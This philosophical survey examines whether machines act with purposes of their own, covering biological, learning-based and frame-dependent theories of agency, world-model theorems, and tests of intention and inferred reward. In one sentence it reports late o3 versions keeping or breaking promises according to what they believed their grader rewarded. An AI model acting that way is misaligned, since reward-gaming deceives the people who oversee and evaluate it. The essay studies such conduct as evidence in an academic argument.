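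*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives this objection a precise form in biology. It requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, to be the source of its activity, and to act by its own norms. The paper uses "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. A gas in a container fails the first condition because only the container separates it from its surroundings. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the second because the mother is the source of the activity, even though it meets the kitten's need. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease fail the third because she is their source but they serve no norm of hers. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

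They express the second condition in three equations. S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which the two affect each other:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S)

Here p is a part of Q. The first two equations make no distinction between agent and environment. In the third, which holds only for a limited time, the agent can change some of the conditions. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in the same way, but the diver's muscles caused the fall.

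The norms come from the way a living thing is organised. In a cell, each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each would run down in isolation. Jaeger (2023) describes this circle in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, the fluid inside the cell lets the proteins fold into working shapes, and a membrane built from these materials keeps the fluid in the right condition. A cell that stops doing this ceases to exist, so there are things it must do whether or not anyone observes it. A program, by contrast, uses no energy to keep itself in existence. It can be stored, erased and reloaded, and it works as well as before.

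The argument against machines is then:

1. An agent acts by norms of its own.
2. A norm is a system's own only if it comes from the system's need to keep itself going.
3. A program has no such need.
4. So a program's goals are not its own but its makers'.
5. So a program is not an agent.

"Agent" here covers much more than things that act intentionally. Jaeger says that this natural agency requires no cognition or intention, and that bacteria have it. Jaeger presents it as a necessary foundation for intentional action.

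Premise 3 is true of almost every program in use, so the argument depends on premise 2. Jaeger ties that premise to life. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because habits or patterns of brain activity could also be processes that sustain one another. They still do not accept a system that only optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still links agency to self-maintenance, and traces that link from the first cells to human autonomy.

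### A hungry robot, a lighthouse and a sheepdog

A robot that must find its own power does not need it in the way an animal needs food, so it is not a clear counterexample to premise 3. If the robot doesn't reach a socket in time, it stops, but its motor and chips stay intact and someone can recharge it next year. Its parts do not keep one another in existence. Jaeger adds that a robot body makes no difference as long as somebody else has to supply the sensors and motors.

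A robot that also had to rebuild its own worn parts would come much closer. Being designed by engineers would not disqualify it, since both papers allow that people might one day build a genuine agent. So it cannot matter in itself that a system's goals first came from someone else, although Jaeger often objects on that ground, as when he writes that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside".

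People also take on goals from outside. A woman might take over her late brother's campaign to save a lighthouse. She didn't think of the campaign, and she loses sleep and spends money on it, but it is now her purpose as much as it was his. Barandiaran and colleagues can account for this case, because they say that a person can internalise a social norm and then be affected by success or failure, for instance in her socially constructed identity. This is a sensible reply, but it widens the meaning of "keeping oneself going" from staying alive to remaining a certain kind of person. Premise 2 then no longer excludes every machine, and they themselves suggest using robots to study behaviour that maintains its own habits.

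A defender of the argument could point out that the woman was free to refuse the campaign while the planner can't refuse its target, but a bacterium can't refuse its goals either.

Evolution causes more trouble for premise 2. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, so spawning does not keep it alive. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most cases of self-sacrifice by their benefit to offspring and relatives. This explains why the behaviour evolved, but it traces the salmon's goal to selection rather than to its need to persist. If selection can give an animal goals of its own, premise 2 is false, and we need another reason to deny that training can do the same for a machine.

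A goal can be an agent's own even if someone else has a claim to it. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd, but when a sheepdog rounds up children, the dog itself wants to round them up. Engineers have a claim to the robot's goal, whereas nobody else has a claim to the salmon's, because evolution has no purposes. That difference doesn't show that the robot's goal isn't its own. A machine can also have a goal that its makers never wanted. The robot that learned to keep dirt away from its sensor wasn't doing so on its makers' behalf, so if the goal belongs to anyone, it belongs to the robot.

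The biological argument does identify something that today's programs lack. A bacterium that finds no food dies, and in that sense the failure is bad *for the bacterium*. It is much harder to say what a program loses by failing. This difference may matter a great deal for whether machines have interests, but the planner's target determines its route whether or not the planner has anything to lose.

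### Whether the hardware matters

Jaeger also argues that in a cell nobody can separate the software from the hardware, because the genes code for the enzymes that read them. Kiefer's *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) bases a theory of motivation on a similar contrast. In living things, small random fluctuations feed into behaviour at larger scales, and beliefs and desires are patterns in that same physical activity. A digital computer works only if its circuits suppress such fluctuations, so that a 0 stays a 0.

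Kiefer compares two uses of fire. Someone who builds a campfire supplies a spark and kindling, and the fire then grows by itself and draws in its own air. In a sign made of flaming letters, the message lies in the arrangement of the letters, so light bulbs would carry it equally well. Kiefer argues that digital computers are like the sign. They can easily store knowledge, because almost any trace can encode information for something that can decode it. But they cannot have desires, because a desire has to produce movement from within, and the physical activity in a digital computer that could produce movement has no essential connection with what the program represents.

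Even if Kiefer is right about brains and computers, fluctuations may just be one of the things brains use to produce motivation, not part of what motivation is. Living things also suppress noise when they need order, as cells do when they correct copying errors in their DNA. Kiefer notes that a computer could take its random numbers from physical noise instead of a formula, and that this would be a first step towards the right kind of machine. Yet if an engineer made this change in a cleaning robot, nobody could tell from its behaviour that anything had changed, or whether the robot was any closer to having desires.

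Kiefer also proposes a difference in behaviour between simulated agents and people. A simulated agent might discover how to rewrite its own control code, but it would judge any change by its present objective, so it would have no motive to change the basic rules that drive it. People do alter some of their basic drives, including innate fears. But their motive usually also comes from something they already want, as when a woman trains herself out of a fear of heights because she wants to climb.

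### Meaning for the machine, and meaning for us

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack agency, without making life a requirement for agency. The argument depends on *intentionality*, which here means being about something, not doing something on purpose. A thermometer that shows 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way, so Keshet calls its intentionality *derived*. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake. When a person sees an animal and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought means something to her whether or not anyone else interprets it, so its intentionality is *intrinsic*.

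Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility:

1. Only an agent that commits itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Such commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and this ability.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

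One could accept all of this and still think that a model acts intentionally, since a two-year-old can throw a spoon on purpose without being morally responsible for it. Premise 4 is the one that matters for the question of purpose.

The thermometer is a poor model for the systems in dispute because its reading only informs a reader. The planner's map, like its target, controls where it drives, so the map can be wrong for the planner's own use even if nobody looks at it. Keshet would answer that this still doesn't make the map meaningful *for* the planner. But then we need to know what else, beyond a system's own use of a map, is required for the map to be meaningful for that system.

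The title refers to how a language model produces text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, as the coin-tossing device also shows. But the software can instead take the most probable token every time, so whether models choose cannot depend on the draw. If a model controlling a cleaning robot gives "dock" a probability of 0.98 when the battery is low and 0.02 when it is full, the draw rarely changes what the robot does. If there is a choice here, it happens in the computation that produces the probabilities.

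Keshet describes that computation as statistical pattern-matching, even in models that write out their reasoning first. Many philosophers hold that a caused action can be free if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard but says language models fail it because statistical correlations govern what they do. However, "statistical" describes how a model learned, not what it learned to respond to. An experimenter can test this by changing one reason and seeing whether the model's decision changes accordingly. That is roughly what happened when late versions of o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what they believed their grader rewarded.

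A *functionalist* holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a state in a computer could be a real desire if it did what desires do. Keshet replies that a system can give the right outputs for its inputs without its states being meaningful for it, and without owning the outputs as commitments. This reply works against someone who looks only at inputs and outputs, but functionalists also care about what happens in between. If a state inside a machine rules out conflicting plans, survives distraction, and leads the machine to make amends after a lapse, the functionalist will ask what else a commitment does. The paper has no answer, because Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical and takes no position on what it consists of.

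Keshet's better evidence is that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. We can check this by showing a model both answers. If it recognised the conflict and then kept to one of the answers in later tasks, that would weaken Keshet's case.

### Goals that come from learning

Keshet also writes that models do not sample during training. That is true when a model learns to predict existing text, but false of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it produced itself. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that this difference separates systems that have goals from those that don't.

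Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an agent acts when an inner state that indicates something about the world produces its behaviour through a learned connection. A bird that has learned to eat red pellets acts in this sense. Butlin objects that by this standard AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, also acts, because it has learned to answer "panda" when its inner activity indicates a panda. AlexNet's answers have no effect on which photograph comes next, so it can't learn to give one answer for the sake of what follows. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and must promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

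DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, meets this condition. After each move it corrects its estimate of the move's value by a fraction of

error = r + γ × (value of the best next move) − (value of the move just made)

where r is the immediate reward, the values are the program's own estimates, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose that a cleaning robot learns this way with γ = 1. Driving to the dock earns nothing at once, but from the dock the best next move is worth 3. If the robot so far values docking at 1, the error is 0 + 3 − 1 = 2, and its estimate for docking goes up. The robot comes to dock *because of* what docking leads to.

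Butlin grounds the goal in this history. Many philosophers of biology explain why hearts are for pumping in a similar way, by saying that hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped. But a heart has only a function, while the learner as a whole has a goal, because the whole system interacts with its surroundings and gets the feedback.

This theory has surprising implications for the cleaning robots. The trained robot is an agent, and remains one after its training ends. The planner is not an agent if its engineers supplied the map, since it has learned nothing. A third robot that learned only to copy the trained robot's movements is not an agent either, even if the two behave identically. It seems odd to deny agency to the planner, which predicts where each route leads and chooses between them on that basis. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holds that a reinforcement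 learner that searches ahead in this way can reasonably be said to act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies agency with the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions, which would make the planner an agent wherever its map came from.

Butlin excludes language models that have only learned to predict text, because their outputs during that training don't affect their later inputs. But he notes that developers also fine-tune some models by reinforcement learning. A model trained this way to carry out long tasks, where each command it issues changes its next input, seems to meet his conditions.

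### Goals that come from an individual history

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want a definition of agency that does not depend on life or consciousness. They say that an agent's actions and goals always depend on what it has learned and achieved so far, what it can do, and its environment, and that these actions and goals in turn change all three. By this definition, a cat that has learned it enjoys pushing mugs off tables is an agent, but a Mars rover is not, because people prescribe what it does.

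They concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents but might become so with additions. They proposed combining a design that gives a model a memory of its own experiences with modules such as Coscientist, which lets a model plan and run chemistry experiments. Developers now routinely give models memory and tools. Whether these systems are agents depends on whether their experiences change their goals as well as their methods. One could test this by giving two copies of a system different histories and then putting both in the same open-ended situation.

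Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny that single-celled organisms are agents in their sense, because these organisms seem to react the same way as others of their kind, regardless of their individual histories. Jaeger, by contrast, considers a single cell the clearest example of an agent.

### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no system simply is or isn't an agent. They divide the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues into four and argue that each depends on a prior decision:

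- *Where the system ends.* When a person explores with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- *What the source of an action is.* The answer depends on which variables we put in our causal model.
- *Whether the system has a goal.* Even a broken thermostat fits some goal, as Dennett's lectern does, so we need a principle for deciding which goals count.
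- *Whether the system adapts.* A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but it never changes as a policy.

Abel and colleagues call these decisions a *reference frame*. They offer a philosophical argument rather than a proof, and leave open how to choose a frame.

The case is strongest for the source of action, because Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what counts as changing the conditions, as the diver does, and what counts as ordinary interaction. The case is weaker for the boundary. They designed their account of self-maintaining processes to find the edge of a cell without an observer's help, and an example of people and sticks doesn't show that the account fails for cells. We can draw a boundary in several places, but that doesn't show that all of them are equally good.

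In *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, Djedovic (2020) argues that if biology cannot do without the concept of an agent, that is evidence that agents exist and are not just a convenient description. The same reasoning could apply to a machine if engineers could not explain what it does without mentioning its goals.

### Evidence, and the word "own"

Experiments can settle much of this dispute. They can show whether a model's decisions respond to reasons, whether its goals change with its history, and whether training gave it a goal its makers never intended. Neuroscientists could also find out how much an animal's persistence or flexibility depends on random fluctuations in its brain. These results would not settle the disagreement over the following three systems, because nobody disputes how they work.

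| Account | What it takes to be an agent | Bacterium | Planner with a supplied map | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Norms that come from keeping itself going | Yes | No | No |
| Butlin | Learning that is sensitive to the later effects of its outputs | No | No | Yes |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Goals and actions that depend on its own continuing history | No | No | No, if nothing changes it after training |
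| *Agency as a functional kind* | Modelling what its possible actions would lead to | Probably not | Yes | Only if it has learned to do so |

The word "agent" means different things in these accounts, and so does "own". A purpose can be a machine's own in the sense that it controls the machine's behavior from within, that the machine acquired it through its own learning, or that the machine is worse off if the purpose is not achieved. The planner's target is its own only in the first sense.

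In everyday life, we also call a purpose someone's own if she would keep it after the person who gave it to her lost interest. Suppose two cleaning robots learn that their makers no longer care about clean rooms. One keeps cleaning. The other stops because its stored target was to do whatever its makers want. Clean rooms were only the makers' purpose for the second robot, but doing what they want may be its own.

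## What theorems about agents prove about their inner structure

The theorems proved so far are about what information about the world a competent agent must contain. None of them proves that every competent agent must represent its purpose. Such a proof would remove the need to argue from examples like cats and cleaning robots.

### Every good regulator

The oldest of these results has the boldest title. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, announced that any regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. A thermostat, for example, responds to changes in the weather and keeps a room at a steady temperature. They measured success by the entropy of the outcome,

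H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. H is 0 if the outcome is always the same.

The proof shows only that the simplest of the best regulators always responds the same way to the same state of the system. *Good regulator theorem* (2021) points out that engineers usually call this kind of "model" a policy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the policy may give the same response to every state. Suppose a deep cellar stays at 12 degrees all year as long as its heater is off. A heater switch rusted in the "off" position is then a perfect regulator, and it counts as a model of the cellar under the theorem.

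*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* explains that the proof also assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani argues that prediction is missing, because a model has to make predictions about the system that the agent can use. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* presents a later version of the theorem that avoids the counterexamples by letting an observer interpret the regulator as having beliefs, though these may be trivial. The observer ascribes this kind of model to the regulator, and can ascribe one to the rusty switch too.

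The theorem doesn't require any particular purpose either. A thermostat that holds a bedroom at 45 degrees has the same entropy as one that holds it at 20.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved a much stronger result about agents that can follow many instructions. The agent's environment has a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and a world model is a set of estimates of those probabilities.

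The simplest instructions name a state or action that must occur now, next or eventually. An experimenter can string these together ("reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher") or offer alternatives ("do this or that"). The *depth* of an instruction is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate δ if, for every instruction up to a certain depth,

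chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance

Suppose there is a raised sill between two rooms, and the cleaning robot gets over it on 70 percent of its attempts. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure can work it out from the robot's first moves:

1. The experimenter offers the robot two alternatives. It can start by driving forwards and then get over the sill on *at most k* of its next ten attempts, or start by turning and then get over on *more than k* of them.
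2. The robot makes its first move, which commits it to one alternative. It can't control how often it will get over the sill, so a perfect robot picks the alternative that is more likely to come true.
3. The experimenter repeats the offer with larger and larger values of k until the robot switches from turning to driving forwards.
4. If the switch comes at k*, the estimated probability is (k* − ½)/10.

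| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | First move of a perfect robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Turn |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Turn |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Drive forwards |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Drive forwards |

The robot switches at 7, so the estimate is 0.65. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. It can switch at any of these because in those rows neither alternative is more than twice as likely as the other at the point where the robot can choose wrongly. Switching any earlier or later would break its failure bound.

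Richens and colleagues proved that for a true probability p and instructions of depth n, the error is never larger than

√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

An instruction to make ten attempts at the sill has depth 21, because each attempt takes two steps, reaching the sill and then getting over it or failing to, and the first move adds one more. A perfect robot's error is then at most 0.14. At depth 2,001 the limit falls to 0.014, and even for a robot with a failure rate of 0.9 it is only 0.046. An agent that can carry out very long instructions must therefore contain accurate information about its world, even if it often fails. But it may know almost nothing about rare events, since an error of 0.01 is small for a probability of 0.7 but large for one of 0.001.

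The researchers also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some instructions, so the bound above no longer guaranteed anything. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with an average error of 0.03 for the agents with the most training. But these agents planned with a model they had learned from experience, so the experiment shows only that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices when the agent has one. The claim about agents built without models still depends on the proof.

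### Agents with only immediate goals

The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent is perfect at bringing about whatever state someone wants next, its choices put no limit on any of the probabilities. In a world where all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, so whatever the agent does is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

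Such an agent's choices still show how its moves compare. If the robot drives forwards when told to be over the sill at the next moment, then driving forwards must work at least as often as its other moves. But the choice doesn't show whether driving forwards works 70 percent of the time or 7 percent, because the agent can do well by knowing only which move is best.

### What "contain" means

The theorem shows that anyone with enough access to the agent's choices can calculate the probabilities. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan, or establish what the agent knows in a deeper sense.

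A robot can have information built into it without representing that information, as a robot that follows a very long list of rules would show. The proof needs competence only on a small set of instructions like the ones about the sill. In a world of 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of starting state, action and result, which makes 20,000 instructions with ten values of k for each. Someone who knew all the probabilities could write down the right first move for each instruction, together with 400 directions for getting from any state to any other. A robot that looked up its moves in this list would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, because one could work out the probabilities from where the first moves switch. But no entry stands for "70 percent", and the robot could not use that figure to follow a new kind of instruction.

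Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of possible instructions grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a list like this quickly becomes impractical. An agent that can follow all of them has to work out its moves somehow, most obviously with a usable model. This is a good practical reason to expect represented world models in capable agents, but it isn't part of the proof.

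Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't see everything. For agents that choose at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tosses a coin for its first move and then does everything right will succeed at least half as often as the best robot, but we can't learn anything about the sill from its coin tosses.

In the extension to agents with poor sensors, instructions refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Davidson's carbon copier is in much the same position when he makes the ten legible copies he intended without knowing that he has succeeded.

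### The goal is an input

In all these results, someone other than the agent supplies its purpose. Richens and colleagues define an agent as a rule that maps a history and a goal to an action. Such an agent needs some internal state that varies with the goal it is given and guides its actions, so it arguably represents its goals. But this follows from the definition rather than the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to the reflex robot or the trained robot, which take no goal as input, so it can't show that a machine with one fixed purpose must represent that purpose.

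The theorem doesn't derive a ranking of ends either. When the robot turns instead of driving forwards, it ranks two first moves by how likely they are to lead to success. Getting over the sill eight times is no better than getting over it twice if both counts fit the alternative the robot picked. The theorem also doesn't require agents to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on preferences.

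Scarcity plays little part in this result. The robot can pursue only one of the two alternatives, so its first move has an opportunity cost. But "eventually" sets no deadline, and the assumption that every state can be reached from every other rules out a battery that goes permanently flat. Cifuentes warns that if slow success counted for less than quick success, the extension to agents with poor sensors might be false.

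### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves what he calls selection theorems, which show that good performance on a set of tasks selects for agents with a certain inner structure. In his main setting the agent doesn't see everything, and every task is a bet. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result. The agent bets on whether the result will occur, the actions are then carried out, and it succeeds if it bet correctly. Its *regret* is

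1 − (its chance of winning) / (the best possible chance of winning)

Nayebi limits only the average regret over many tests and histories, so the agent may do badly on some of them. For a single bet, let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse side and m the distance between the true probability and one half. The regret is then

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If a result has a probability of 0.9 and the agent bets against it one time in ten, the agent's regret is 0.1 × 1.6/1.8 = 0.09. If the probability is 0.51, the agent can bet on the wrong side every time and have a regret of only 0.04. An agent with low average regret must therefore bet correctly when one result is much more likely than the other, but it can bet wrongly when the two are almost equally likely.

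Suppose a cleaning robot works in a hotel with two corridors that look identical to its camera. Staff leave the dock at the end of the east corridor on nine days out of ten and at the end of the west corridor on the tenth. We can treat the robot's choice between driving on and turning round as a bet on whether driving on will lead to the dock. The chance is 0.9 in the east corridor and 0.1 in the west, so the robot should drive on in the east and turn round in the west.

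If the robot relies only on its current camera image, it has to treat the two corridors alike. Whether it always bets "yes", always bets "no" or tosses a coin, it wins half its bets if it is in each corridor equally often, so its average regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44. If it remembers which way it turned when it left the lobby, it can win 90 percent of its bets in both corridors, with no regret.

Nayebi's theorem covers all cases of this kind:

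average regret ≥ (share of cases confused) × 2m / (1 + 2m)

A case is confused if the agent's memory is the same after two histories that call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least m. In the hotel, the share of confused cases is 1 and m is 0.4, which gives 0.44 again. Any robot with average regret below 0.44 must have a memory that differs between the corridors at least some of the time.

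The robot needs only one bit, which could be stored as a number in a file or as the angle at which a wheel came to rest. It doesn't need a map of the hotel or the concept of a corridor. The bit has to affect what the robot does, whereas the probabilities an experimenter extracts from a list of rules may play no part in the robot's choices.

Even an agent that bets perfectly may not reveal what it expects. Someone who thinks a result has a chance of 0.7 makes the same bet as someone who thinks it has a chance of 0.9. Nayebi proves this and shows how to find the agent's estimate by offering it a choice between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance. The earlier example used gambles in the same way to measure the utility of tea.

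Nayebi also considers agents that face several kinds of situation, or *regimes*, in which the same question calls for opposite bets. An agent with low regret must keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares the variables that do this with emotions, since both can influence behaviour across many tasks, but he describes the result as a claim about organisation and not about emotion as such. The result does not prove that capable agents need valuations, because a regime can be anything that reverses the right bet, such as whether it is the day on which staff move the dock, and a robot can keep track of the day without having feelings about it.

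In his theorems, as in those of Richens and colleagues, the agent's goal of winning its bets is set from outside. The bets it faces determine what it has to contain. If nobody ever asked the hotel robot about the dock, it could forget which way it had turned.

### Systems that would act differently

Two other papers define agency and intention by what a system would do if the world worked differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may reduce the flow of water as well as a plug, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

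The main example is a mouse on ice. It can go left or right, but it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped three quarters of the time, it would do better to go left, and would do so if it had learned about the change.

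Further experiments can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If an experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, because its position mattered only for getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies an agent's decisions and goals correctly, but they assume that the agent always maximises its expected utility. Given that assumption, the experiments show which outcomes the utility depends on, but not that there is a utility inside the mouse.

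Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intending an outcome. Roughly, an agent acted with the intention of causing an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since a guarantee that it would be destroyed anyway would not have stopped him.

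Both definitions apply to the planner that drives to its dock, snags a cable on the way and unplugs a lamp. Suppose it assigns 10 points to a full battery, subtracts 1 for the drive and assigns 0 to the lamp. Driving then scores 9 points and staying put scores 0.

- *Is it an agent?* Suppose someone rewires the dock so that it drains batteries. If the planner's estimates take in the change, it stays away from the dock, so it is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.
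- *Did it intend to charge its battery?* Suppose someone guarantees that the battery will be full even if the planner stays put. Staying is then worth 10, which is more than 9, so it did.
- *Did it intend to unplug the lamp?* If the lamp were going to lose power anyway, staying would still be worth 0. The planner would still drive, so it did not.

Ward and colleagues also require the set of intended outcomes to be as small as possible. Without that condition, a full battery and an unplugged lamp would pass the test as a pair, so the lamp would count as intended.

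### Whether these definitions need a represented goal

Kenton and colleagues' definition requires only that the system would adapt, and whether it counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. The reflex robot would keep following its beacon to a dock that drained it, and so would the trained robot, because its policy no longer changes. Neither is an agent by itself. But the reflex robot's makers would have written different rules for such a dock, and training would have produced a different policy, so each robot together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say the same about thermostats. They regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. In the terms used so far, that is a built-in purpose.

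Ward and colleagues give two versions of their definition. The *subjective* version uses the agent's own causal beliefs and utility, which must be found or assumed before applying it. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when, out of nervousness, he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Under the subjective version, the killing is unintentional because Louis didn't believe the pedestrian was his uncle.

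In the *behavioural* version, an experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system's policy changes. This test needs neither beliefs nor utility. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system picks the best policy after every such intervention and switches policy only when it gains by switching, conditions that few real systems meet.

Researchers applied a behavioural test of intention to programs that had learned CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. One program had been trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the character, the program ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was put in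 front of the character.

Ward and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. In a third test, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence, besides telling the model that the outcome was guaranteed, may have made it recognise what the text was about or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

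These tests also don't match the behavioural definition, which is about whether the *policy* changes, because they measure whether the *output* changes. If someone puts a full battery into the reflex robot while it is driving to its dock, it stops driving and goes back to brushing. The robot would pass a test like the one with the banana, even though its policy hasn't changed, since the same rule about 20 percent produced both movements. To show that a system intended an outcome, an experimenter would need to guarantee that outcome in a way that none of the system's existing rules covers.

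### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. The procedure of Richens and colleagues derives a world model from a policy and its goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to derive the reward that the agent is maximising from a policy and a world model. If it always gave a unique answer, we could find out what an agent values by watching it.

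It does not. A reward of 0 for everything fits any behaviour whatever, because nothing the agent does could earn it more. Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a cleaning robot always drives straight to its dock when it has finished. It may be trying to reach the dock, to fill its battery or to get close to the beacon. In its usual home, all three lead to the same movements. Changing the home separates them:

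| What the robot values | Usual home | Beacon moved to the bathroom | Dock broken, spare charger in the bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being on its dock | Dock | Dock | Dock |
| A full battery | Dock | Dock | Bedroom |
| Being near the beacon | Dock | Bathroom | Dock |

Richens and colleagues cite a result that one can fully determine a reward only by knowing the best policy in each of several environments. The table illustrates why. But the method presupposes that the agent maximises some reward well. If the robot drives to the broken dock, it may value the dock itself, or it may value a full battery and not know that the dock is broken. One can't tell which without knowing what the robot believes.

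Two robots can have different rewards and still behave the same way in every home. Suppose one robot gets 10 points for reaching its dock, which is outside the kitchen. Another gets the same 10 points, plus 5 whenever it enters the kitchen and minus 5 whenever it leaves. Over any trip that starts outside the kitchen and ends at the dock, the kitchen points cancel out and both robots earn 10. They will therefore choose the same routes, although only the second has a stored reward for entering the kitchen.

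A robot that scores each route and takes the highest-scoring one behaves exactly like a robot that reverses the sign of every score and takes the lowest. Whether a high score marks a good route or a bad one therefore depends on how the rest of the machine uses it, and can't be determined from behavior alone.

Finally, an agent may not store any valuation at all. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random. An engineer could also record what the planner does in every situation it can meet in a list of homes, and copy the record into a second robot. Any reward that fits the planner's behavior in those homes fits the second robot's equally well, but the second robot only looks up its next move.

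## What simulation studies can and cannot show

A simulation study covers only the agents somebody built, whereas a theorem covers every agent that meets its assumptions. But one simulated agent could be enough to refute the claim that an agent must represent a purpose, value things or understand scarcity in order to act.

### What one simulated agent can prove

A simulated agent, like any other machine, counts against the need for a concept of purpose, value or scarcity only if it really acts intentionally and really lacks that concept. If it acts intentionally and has the concept, we learn only that the concept, together with everything else the programmer supplied, was enough in that simulated world.

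A failure is also weak evidence. If a modeller removes X and every agent starves, perhaps no agent can do without X, but the training may instead have been too short or the network too small.

### An agent with no part that selects actions

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty has to look for either food or water first. Many models of animals and robots include an internal mechanism that selects between behaviours such as "find food" and "find water". Seth (1998), in *Evolving Action Selection and Selective Attention Without Actions, Attention, or Selection*, built a simulated agent without such a mechanism.

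The agent has two wheels and two batteries, one recharged by food and the other by water. Three pairs of sensors respond to the nearest food, the nearest water and the nearest trap. Each sensor connects directly to the wheel on its own side through three links that are always active. The world contains three items of food, three of water and nine traps. Both batteries start at 200 and lose one unit per time step. Touching a trap is fatal.

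Seth evolved the links with a program rather than designing them by hand. The program generated 100 agents at random, scored them, and bred new ones from the better scorers with small mutations. Agents that foraged well appeared after about 200 generations.

Battery levels change how strongly the links respond. Leaving out a second, simpler adjustment, the formula is

new output = old output × [1 + α(B − 100)/100]

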